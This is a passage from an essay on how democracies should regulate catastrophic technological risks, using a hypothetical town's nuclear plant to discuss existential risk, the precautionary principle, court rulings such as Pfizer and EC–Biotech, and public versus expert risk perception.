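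The first two steps are plausible, but ignorance about the best system gives only weak support for dropping the requirement. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 1 in 6 under democracy, a figure Porter and Gibbons take from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the total risk. Suppose also that some untried system is equally likely to lower the risk to 1 in 12 or raise it to 1 in 4. Its average risk is ½ × (1/12 + 1/4) = 1/6, so a society that switched permanently would gain nothing. Switching would help only if the society could detect that the new system was worse and return to democracy. The average risk would then fall to ½ × (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/8, ignoring the danger during the trial.

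As Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, nobody can find out which system best prevents extinction by waiting for one to fail. Societies would have to judge by indirect signs, such as how well a system promotes informed, long-term decisions. People who had given up their equal votes would also have lost the most obvious peaceful means of getting them back. If the new rulers never returned power, the result could be the kind of lasting tyranny that Porter and Gibbons themselves count as an existential catastrophe.

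Their argument also has trouble meeting the standard they take from Rawls, who allowed unequal liberty only where it benefits the people with less of it. Porter and Gibbons say that citizens who accepted less political power would plausibly gain better protection for their lives. But if nobody knows which system is safest, nobody can yet show those citizens that they would gain. The same doubt could be used against other liberties, such as a free press, since nobody knows that it always minimises existential risk and a newspaper might publish the recipe for an easily made nuclear bomb. Porter and Gibbons accept that other requirements of justice might have to be given up if they hinder prevention.

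They have a better answer to people who point to democracy's record. They argue that today's democracies may do better than today's dictatorships because democracies are liberal rather than because everyone can vote, and that no one has tried most of the alternatives. They also doubt that reforms such as an ombudsman for future generations would be enough, because voters who cared more about the future could still misunderstand it. These arguments are a good reason to keep looking for better institutions. But even if a society without equal votes could be just, that would not entitle officials in an existing democracy to ignore a vote they have lost.

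### Who defines the danger

If survival overrides a vote, somebody has to decide what threatens survival and what to do about it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unrepresentative group has had too much influence over both decisions. They say that much research on existential risk relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which aims to maximise happiness in the future, often through vast numbers of technologically enhanced beings. Few people are known to share this vision. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some of those would support maximising total happiness. The research centres are clustered around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and billionaires have funded much of the work.

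How much people value technological progress affects which remedies they find acceptable. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if a nuclear war killed everyone, but also if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Giving up technological development then looks like another form of failure, which makes surveillance look necessary. Someone who would be content with that billion-year future has another option, which is to stop building dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp say that scholars have not shown why bans and moratoriums would be harder to achieve than precisely speeding up some technologies and slowing others. As an example of a successful restriction, they cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research.

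Cremer and Kemp are somewhat unfair to Bostrom when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution", because he declines to say whether these measures would be desirable overall. They are right, though, that his qualifications could be overlooked. In a summary for policymakers at the start of his article, Bostrom writes that a general defence against easily misused black balls would need worldwide surveillance, but does not mention that the surveillance might do more harm than good.

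Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and other deliberative bodies to judge proposals for reducing existential risk before governments adopt them. They argue that the public will bear the consequences and that diverse groups often solve problems better than uniform groups of experts. Voters are also unlikely to tolerate a plan that might kill many of them. As evidence that democracy limits disasters, they point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. But a famine is visible and hurts people who can vote at the next election, while an extinction risk may give no warning, and there would be no election after extinction. Their evidence therefore does not fully answer Porter and Gibbons's worry about short-term thinking.

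The two sides are closer on institutions than they appear. Porter and Gibbons define democracy by equal and universal suffrage, so they count rule by randomly chosen lawmakers as a non-democratic alternative, while Cremer and Kemp see deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens as a way to make decisions more democratic. A randomly chosen assembly that studied a reactor or a virus before voting on it could give both sides much of what they want.

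### The state as a source of catastrophe

Huemer observes that, until now, only governments could kill more than a few thousand people. This is a reason to fear individuals who gain that ability, but it also means that his remedy would give more power to the only kind of organisation that has killed on that scale. States have massacred their own citizens and caused famines within their borders. A world government with total surveillance would leave its victims nowhere to flee, and no outside power could overthrow it.

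Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers that they then misuse or never give up. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and built much of its surveillance network on it. Earlier, the threat of nuclear war had led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. That result is suggestive, but governments that are already coping badly may be more likely to use such powers. The United States was a democracy when it adopted both the Patriot Act and its nuclear policy, so its history also weakens their claim that democracy works as a safeguard.

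They add that the organisations most likely to run a surveillance system, such as armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states, often create the dangers themselves. A system that watched every amateur biologist but exempted a military laboratory would miss an important source of risk.

Bostrom replies that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone could use the system. Michael Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, has likewise looked for provably beneficial forms of surveillance. Such safeguards might stop a corrupt official but would be much less useful against a government that controlled all the parties whose agreement it needed.

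### Whether free societies are safer

Some critics think Bostrom underestimates how well free societies can protect themselves. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, but it does not help if one person is enough to cause it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger objection that inventions can also counter one another's dangers. Cheap vaccines or better masks could defeat an engineered virus without anyone having to watch every laboratory.

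The essay describes an urn that holds one black ball, representing a dangerous technology, and one white ball, representing its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes first half the time, but if they draw both together, they always have the antidote when they need it. A society in which many people are free to invent draws more balls at once, so it should be less likely to face a danger without a defence. A government that steers all research may suppress the antidote by mistake, with no independent researchers left to correct the error. Restrictions can also stop harmless uses of a technology without stopping dangerous ones. If countries banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would obey, while a government that wanted bombs might not.

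In this model, every danger has an antidote, and discovering it is enough. In practice, a murderer has to release a virus only once, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. Even if scientists discovered both on the same day, the virus could spread before the vaccine reached people. The essay gives a good reason to keep defensive research free, but a much weaker one to let everybody work on the virus in the meantime. A legislature could protect vaccine research and still require a licence to make dangerous DNA, and it could do so by an ordinary majority vote, without putting cameras on anyone.

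## How much evidence of danger a restriction needs

Everyone in the invented town accepts that the plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing them all. Legislators seldom have such a number. They may have conflicting estimates, or only an argument that something could go badly wrong, and they still have to decide whether that justifies a restriction.

### When the engineers disagree

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a town that goes by expected value forbids the plant when the yearly risk is above 1 in 20,000, so it would forbid the plant at 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that one team of engineers estimates the risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000.

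| Yearly chance of an accident | Expected deaths a year | Cost of those deaths | Net value of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | $1 million | +$49 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | $50 million | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $100 million | −$50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1 billion | −$950 million |

The town can still use expected value if it can say how much it trusts each team. If it trusts them equally, the average risk is about 1 in 2,000, and the plant's expected costs far exceed its benefits. They would still exceed the benefits if the town gave the pessimists only a 5 per cent chance of being right. It would be a mistake to compromise on the figure midway between the teams in orders of magnitude, about 1 in 32,000, and approve the plant, because the two possible errors are so unequal. Building costs the town $950 million a year if the pessimists are right, while refusing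 costs it only $49 million a year if the optimists are.

A small minority of alarmed experts can therefore be enough to stop the plant. That is reasonable if they have good arguments, but people without good arguments could have the same effect by giving a high enough estimate of the danger.

If the town has no idea how much to trust either team, it could use a worst-case rule. The best known is maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building is that everyone dies, and the worst outcome of a ban is that each resident goes without $500 a year. Maximin therefore forbids the plant, however safe the engineers make it, as long as an accident remains possible.

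*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for this kind of caution: ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of relying on probabilities that nobody can determine, and risk-avoidance, the idea that people should give more weight to worse scenarios even when they know exactly how likely those are. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution and can support rules that give bad scenarios extra weight without ignoring the rest. For example, a town that counted each death in a total disaster twice would refuse the plant at any risk above 1 in 40,000. On this view, the town would still have a reason for extra caution after its engineers agreed on the probability.

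### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection before anyone has proved a danger. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration is a weak version. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage (quoted in *European Communities*, a 2006 WTO panel report on genetically modified crops). The company can't defeat a ban under this rule just by pointing out that no reactor of this type has ever failed. But the rule doesn't require the town to impose a ban, and someone who judges policies by expected value could accept all of it.

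Strong versions of the precautionary principle require people to take precautions. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), an activity should not proceed unless people fully understand its potential adverse effects. Taken literally, this rule would stop almost every new technology. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) defends precaution but reports a common complaint that existing versions of the principle are too vague to guide decisions.

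The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a version that is neither trivial nor absurd. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he takes up John Rawls's account of when maximin makes sense and argues that people may attend only to the worst case when four conditions hold:

- They have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
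- The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are all realistic possibilities.

With a known risk of 1 in 10,000, the town fails the first condition and should weigh probabilities in the ordinary way. If the engineers' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand and nobody can tell who is right, the town may meet all four conditions. The second condition is the hardest to apply to a whole town, because $500 a year matters little to a surgeon but a great deal to someone who can't pay for heating. A majority that doesn't need the money could easily conclude that no one else in the town needs it either.

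The fourth condition addresses a point made by another philosopher, Neil Manson: if the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, then the bare possibility that the precaution will cause a catastrophe is enough to forbid it. Gardiner avoids this problem by excluding unrealistic outcomes. His rule lets the town act without knowing how probable a catastrophe is, but the town still needs evidence to show which outcomes are realistic.

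*There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. That may well be true of precaution in general, but legislators can still use the four conditions to recognise one kind of case in which worst-case reasoning is defensible.

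### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including the restriction itself. Suppose that without the plant the town would go on burning coal, and that the soot kills about twelve residents a year. A rule against any activity that might kill people forbids the reactor and the coal. It also forbids switching off the electricity, because patients in the hospital would die. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them only because they notice some dangers and overlook others, as when residents who have just watched a film about a meltdown apply it to reactors and forget about soot.

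Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions must be proportionate, which he takes to mean consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also forbid it. It is efficient if no cheaper consistent precaution would achieve the same aim. A precaution can pass the consistency test only if people say in advance how severe a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, for the rule to apply.

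The town might ban anything that scientists have good reason to think could kill more than 1,000 people in one accident. That rule would forbid the reactor but permit coal, so the town could consistently ban one and allow the other. If building the reactor forty kilometres away would protect residents as well as a ban and cost them less, it would be more efficient than a ban.

Steel's reply defeats the charge that precaution always contradicts itself, but it does not guarantee a sensible result. At 1 in 10,000, the reactor has ten expected deaths a year and coal kills twelve, yet the town's consistent rule leads it to choose coal. If the rule counted all deaths over a century, it would forbid both, and the town would have to look for a third source of power. The outcome depends on how the town words the rule, which is a good reason to settle the wording before anyone proposes a particular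 plant. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle that lets people concentrate on the worst case, as long as they also consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

### An estimate is only as good as its argument

Both expected value and Gardiner's conditions depend on knowing when to believe a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has calculated it on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

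P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The expert's report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even if it does, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The total is then

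0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Almost all the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake.

The correction hardly matters for the town, because one in a million is still far below 1 in 20,000. But if an accident would kill eight billion people, the correction raises the expected number of deaths from 8 to about 8,000.

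A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts suggesting that staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill.

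Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that it had less than a 1 in 500 million chance per year of producing the kind of strange matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation had about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, far more than the risk the physicists had calculated. The argument did contain a flaw, because it used the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety, when people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction. They put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion that the collider was safe appears to have been right.

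That episode shows how hard it is to estimate P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues calculate how low this chance must be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They think assuming so low a figure requires further argument. But nobody has much evidence for a higher figure either, and an opponent of any experiment could choose one high enough to rule it out.

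When a danger has no plausible mechanism, acting and not acting seem equally likely to cause it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, for example, but so might not dropping it. A safety case can rest on several independent arguments. The Geneva physicists argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if black holes were both stable and dangerous, certain old stars would not have lasted as long as they have. All three arguments would have to fail before the danger became real. Independent arguments seem more useful to a legislature than a lower estimate of the odds. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of those physicists spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance that such a figure is mistaken is so much larger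 than the figure itself that a court learns very little from it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from a rule much like Feinberg's, that a bigger disaster justifies concern at a lower probability. The article compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after NASA dismissed warnings from its contractors' engineers. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, and the article argues that decision-makers often have only rough expert judgments. Critics reply that anybody could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The article answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. However, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on the subject and found many of the claims unsubstantiated.

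### Pfizer and the antibiotics

Courts have had to distinguish evidence from conjecture. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make livestock grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to people, so that doctors could no longer rely on these drugs or related ones. Nobody had proved that this happened. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

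According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), Denmark banned virginiamycin before the EU did, although its own veterinary laboratory conceded that Danish doctors did not yet use the related human drugs and that there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought Denmark's data did not justify a ban. Danish officials then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people. The committee replied that the experiment contained nothing new, but the Council banned the drug anyway.

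In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on antibiotic additives. Governments may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", but they need not wait for conclusive proof, because a rule for preventing harm would be useless if it applied only after the harm had appeared. They also may not aim for zero risk, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Within these limits, the court let political authorities decide how much risk is too much. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. If they reject their experts' opinion, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

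The court applied these requirements leniently. It held that the committee's remark about the rats was not a proper scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons, but it then excused the Council from obtaining one. In a companion case, it let the Council ban another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without asking the committee about that drug, since the EU already had research on others in the same class. The court was lenient partly because it regarded resistance as virtually irreversible. It was willing to protect drugs that doctors did not yet use often, because they might need them later.

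A government needs more evidence under *Pfizer* than under *Jacobson*, where Justice Harlan would have let legislators rely on common belief. It needs less than under Montana's computing law, which requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary". The town would probably meet the *Pfizer* standard with the pessimistic engineers' report, if the report explained how an accident could happen and cited data. A resident's conviction that reactors are unnatural would not be enough.

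### The WTO and genetically modified crops

European governments had less success defending restrictions under international trade law. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified products. The Europeans denied that any moratorium existed. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel in *EC–Biotech* found that a moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003, and that Europe had unduly delayed decisions on 24 of the 27 products at issue.

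Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) explain in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* that the panel objected to how Europe had applied its own rules. It did not decide whether the genetically modified crops were safe or how much protection Europeans were entitled to choose. The panel gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length, and did not find undue delay even for a modified potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. Governments could take the time they reasonably needed to check a product. But they could not use developing science as a reason to put off every decision, since unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline" of having to decide.

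Several countries had also banned crops that European regulators had already assessed and approved. The relevant treaty requires such measures to rest on a risk assessment. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally on the information available, but it must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time. The panel held that evidence is insufficient only when it is too limited to allow a proper risk assessment, rejecting Europe's argument that it is insufficient whenever it falls short of what a responsible legislator needs. European regulators had already done such assessments, so the national bans broke the treaty.

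This reading gives too much weight to whether an assessment exists. An official study that puts the town's risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 might count as sufficient, even though it leaves the main question open. Oliva and Zarrilli warn that one country's assessment could stop all the others from acting provisionally. The WTO's appeal body had been more generous in an earlier case about beef from hormone-treated cattle. It said panels should remember that "responsible, representative governments" commonly act with prudence when damage to health could be irreversible.

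The panel did allow a minority scientific view to support a ban if that view appears in the risk assessment itself. The town should therefore make sure that its official report includes the pessimists' estimate and their reasons.

A government can break a trade treaty and still have legitimate authority over its own citizens, because the treaty is a promise to other states. In December 2006, a few months after the *EC–Biotech* ruling, a large majority of EU governments voted to let Austria keep its bans on two types of genetically modified maize. Neither *Pfizer* nor *EC–Biotech* settles what a government may do when public fear grows but the evidence stays the same, as arguably happened in Germany after Fukushima.

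### Collingridge's dilemma

A legislature that asks for more evidence faces Collingridge's dilemma, because it usually has to act later, when a restriction costs more. Study alone may not produce the evidence sooner. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that many of its effects appear only after people have built it on a large scale.

Suppose the town believes the optimistic engineers and approves the plant. Over the next twenty years it demolishes the coal station, and factories move in for the cheap electricity, so losing the plant would now cost the town $200 million a year instead of $50 million. Engineers then establish that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 after all. The expected deaths still cost $100 million a year, which is more than the town would have lost by refusing the plant but less than it would lose by closing it. The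 town therefore keeps a plant it would have refused had it known the risk, even though its arithmetic is right both times.

The early evidence may be biased as well. The law review article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries where nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught. They argue that political pressure leads officials to interpret the uncertainty optimistically, which leads to overfishing. A company that has already bought land for a reactor could put similar pressure on a town.

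Late control can still work. Car makers sold millions of dirty cars before regulators made them clean up the exhaust, and air quality recovered. But as the article acknowledges, it works only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly before the controls take effect. Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies that people can correct or abandon cheaply if they turn out badly. For the town, that might mean keeping the coal station in working order for a few years after the reactor opens.

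### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a presumption of liberty, a town that wants to restrict a technology has to show that it is dangerous, and if it can't, the company may proceed. This rule suits rental scooters better than nuclear reactors, because a reactor accident could do far more harm.

The engineers' disagreement shows how valuable waiting can be. Suppose a two-year study could establish which team is right, and the town trusts them equally. If the town builds the plant now, it loses about $450 million a year on average. If it bans the plant forever, it neither gains nor loses. If it imposes a moratorium during the study and then builds only if the optimists are right, it has an even chance of gaining $49 million a year from then on. The moratorium is the best of the three options, even though nobody has proved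 that the plant is too dangerous.

It is fairer to divide the burden of proof than to make the company prove the plant harmless, which nobody could do. People who want a restriction should first have to identify a credible way the technology could cause grave and irreversible harm, with evidence that other scientists can check. This requirement would exclude the dropped pencil. Those who want to build should then have to show that the risk is below a limit the legislature has set in advance, such as 1 in 100,000 a year. They know the design best and stand to profit from it, so they can reasonably pay for the tests, but they shouldn't be the only ones to interpret the results. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another, as devil's advocate, tries to demonstrate a danger.

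The legislature should have duties too. If it can raise the standard of proof each time the company meets it, the moratorium becomes a permanent ban that nobody voted for. The treaty applied in *EC–Biotech* is a sensible model because, when governments adopt provisional measures, it requires them to seek better evidence and review the measures.

The risk of irreversible harm from a technology does not settle whether to restrict it if the restriction would also cause irreversible harm. If coal soot kills twelve residents a year, a two-year moratorium on the reactor would lead to twenty-four deaths, which are as irreversible as any the reactor could cause. If the town trusts both teams equally, it should expect about a hundred deaths from the reactor over the same two years, so waiting still saves lives on average. If the town gave the pessimists less than about a 12 per cent chance of being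 right, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. The town would then do better to let the company build while the study continued, provided that it could still close the plant afterwards.

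## When the public and the experts disagree about danger

Suppose the town's study ends, and both teams of engineers agree that the plant has a 1 in 30,000 chance each year of killing everyone. That is about three expected deaths a year. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths cost less than the plant is worth. The engineers call the plant safe enough, but 60 per cent of residents vote to forbid it. Whether the residents should get their way depends partly on why they disagree with the engineers.

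### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to mountain climbing. Three of the groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and members of a business and professional club. The fourth was made up of risk experts. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and rated the others in proportion. *Rating the Risks* reports that League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while club members ranked it eighth and experts twentieth.

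The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year, but lay people's did so only loosely. For nuclear power, fear of a disaster seems to explain most of the gap. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had concluded that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and put the odds against it in the next year at two million to one. But that death toll left out later cancers, which probably account for nearly all of the deaths from Chernobyl. An estimate of 10,000 deaths was therefore less far off than it looks beside the figure of 3,300, though the omission does less to justify an estimate of 100,000.

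The groups also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much those groups dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities helped predict the experts' ratings.

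Some of these qualities matter morally. A resident who never agreed to live beside a reactor has a complaint that a mountaineer does not, even if climbing is more dangerous. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason for a ban, because it can fade without the technology becoming any safer. Slovic thought officials had to consider both qualities. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he warned that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how the public thinks about hazards.

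### Cultural cognition

If people fear a technology because they don't understand it, teaching them more science should bring them closer to the experts. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* with 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, and solved arithmetic word problems. Those who knew more science were very slightly less worried about climate change (a correlation of −0.05), as were those who were better with numbers (−0.09). According to *Key Insight*, a post from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, the less worried people answered an average of 12.6 out of 22 questions correctly, compared with 12.3 for the more worried.

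Values made a much larger difference. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference with individual decisions, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want less rank and more collective provision, rated it at 7.4. The gap was widest among people who scored best on science and arithmetic, and the same was true for nuclear power.

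Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls this "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of one's own group. He thinks it makes sense for the individual. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City can't change the climate by worrying about it, but he may lose friends at work. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) examines why the public disagrees about facts on which most scientists agree, and finds that the same tendency affects how people see the experts.

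A survey can't show that values cause the beliefs, but a later experiment by Kahan and other researchers provides stronger evidence. They gave people a table of invented results and asked what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more likely to read it correctly, whatever their politics. When the table was about gun control, numerical skill helped liberals a great deal if the correct answer was that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives if it was that crime had gone up. It helped neither group much when the correct answer was unwelcome.

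Most risks do not divide people this way. Americans who know more science are more likely to agree with scientists about food colourings, mobile phone radiation and genetically modified (GM) food, whichever cultural group they belong to. In 2015, 37 per cent of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of the scientists in a national association. Better science teaching might narrow that gap, but it would probably do less to narrow the gap over nuclear power.

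### Which judgements deserve weight

Cass Sunstein wanted to give expert cost-benefit analysts a larger role in regulating risk, on the principle that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". Kahan, Slovic and two co-authors replied that public fears express values, so regulators who dismiss the fears also override those values. The philosophers Andreas Christiansen and Bjørn Hallsson agree with Sunstein's principle but think it is harder to apply than he supposes.

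A demand for a ban usually combines a belief about the facts with a judgement about how much the possible outcomes matter. Christiansen and Hallsson argue that a government should ideally respond to what people would want if none of their factual beliefs contradicted established science. Suppose a resident votes against the plant because she thinks a reactor can explode like an atomic bomb. If she would vote for it after learning that it can't, her current vote deserves little weight.

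Her neighbour accepts the engineers' figure but gives each death in a total disaster double weight, which makes the plant's expected harm greater than its benefit. He has made no factual mistake. His weighting is a value judgement, and the engineers also made one when they called the plant "safe enough".

The two residents cast identical ballots, so no one can tell from the result how many voters were mistaken. Cost-benefit analysts try to solve this problem by combining scientific estimates of a danger with the price people put on avoiding it. They infer that price from surveys, or from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that a worker's wage shows how he values a danger he did not choose. Some people refuse to answer the surveys or give absurd figures because they object to pricing such things at all, and analysts usually discard their answers.

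Christiansen and Hallsson also reject the idea that a false belief deserves weight because it expresses someone's values. Suppose egalitarians want to restrict a chemical because they think it is poisonous. If they would drop the demand once they learned the chemical was harmless, a government that refuses the restriction has not overridden their values. If they would still want the restriction, Christiansen and Hallsson suspect a general hostility to industry, which is a poor reason to restrict something harmless.

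Voters can have good reasons to refuse even a perfectly safe reactor. They might not want to depend on one company for their electricity, much as they might not want a quarry to spoil a valley. But the majority should then defend the ban on those grounds, and it loses the extra latitude that courts allow for protecting life.

The same test applies when a majority wants to allow what the experts consider dangerous. Suppose the engineers had agreed on a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 60 per cent voted for the plant because an advertising campaign had persuaded them that it was much safer. Their vote would rest on a factual error and expose the other 40 per cent to a danger they had understood correctly. Even a well-informed majority would have to answer the dissenters' objection to being put at risk.

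Christiansen and Hallsson hold that when scientists are uncertain, they should not choose one answer for everybody. If the evidence permits two conclusions and each supports a different law, either law can be legitimate. So while the town's engineers still disagreed, its voters could side with the pessimists without contradicting science.

To find out what informed people would want, Christiansen and Hallsson favour structured deliberation, in which citizens learn the facts and argue about them before deciding. *The ‘Better Argument’ in Legitimate Risk Governance* defends a similar approach against proposals to hand such decisions to experts. Deliberation has some experimental support. People assess unwelcome evidence more fairly after writing a short essay about a value important to them. In another of Kahan's studies, hierarchical individualists took a climate study more seriously after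 reading that the world would need geoengineering, a technological remedy that does not require limits on industry.

### Whether the public must take part

During Europe's dispute over GM crops, many scholars and officials concluded that if deliberation helps, governments are obliged to provide it. They had first assumed that opposition would fade as people learned more, but in surveys, knowledge was at best weakly connected to approval. They then turned to forums such as the consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people questions experts over three or four days and writes recommendations for parliament.

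Christiansen, with the philosophers Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel, asks whether a law on GM crops is less legitimate without a forum of this kind. They find that the leading theories of legitimacy do not imply that it is:

- Some theories call a law legitimate if everyone affected would accept it when fully rational and informed. A forum might reveal what such people would accept, but only if it first corrected the participants' mistakes. Supporters of these forums wanted to treat lay people and scientists as equals, not to educate one side.
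- John Rawls held that laws need reasons which all reasonable citizens can share. The belief that GM crops are unnatural, or that scientists who make them are playing God, is not such a reason. A forum that gave it weight could make a law less legitimate.
- Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier let citizens use religious and other personal reasons to reject a coercive law, but say that a coercive law must be justified to everyone it binds. Someone who thinks GM crops unnatural therefore can't impose a ban on that ground alone. He could block a law that coerced him, but it is doubtful that letting other farmers grow the crops does so.
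- On procedural theories, ordinary elections and public debate can be enough. Defenders of special forums would have to explain why GM crops need one if taxes and schools do not.

A forum might still be needed to repair a debate that had shut some people out. The three philosophers doubt that this happened with GM crops, since European newspapers and campaign groups gave the critics plenty of attention. They also point out that the few people in such a forum are unelected.

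The philosophers' argument refutes the claim that special forums are required, but it leaves open whether forums produce better information or wider acceptance. It also does not show that it is impermissible for a majority to ban GM crops by an ordinary vote. Rawls's theory would limit the reasons for a ban to those that everyone can understand and share, but voters worried about health or about a few companies controlling the food supply could offer such reasons. The philosophers consider the worry about corporate control reasonable, but think patent and competition law would deal with it better than a ban.

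### Voters with little reason to learn

Most people vote without taking part in any forum, and many of them know little about the question. In *Liberalism’s Uneasy Relationship with Democracy*, Somin (2026), a law professor at George Mason University, agrees with Porter and Gibbons that voters have little reason to study the issues, because one vote is so unlikely to decide the result. In an American presidential election, the chance is about 1 in 60 million. He thinks most people who do follow politics are "political fans", who judge new information the way sports fans judge a referee.

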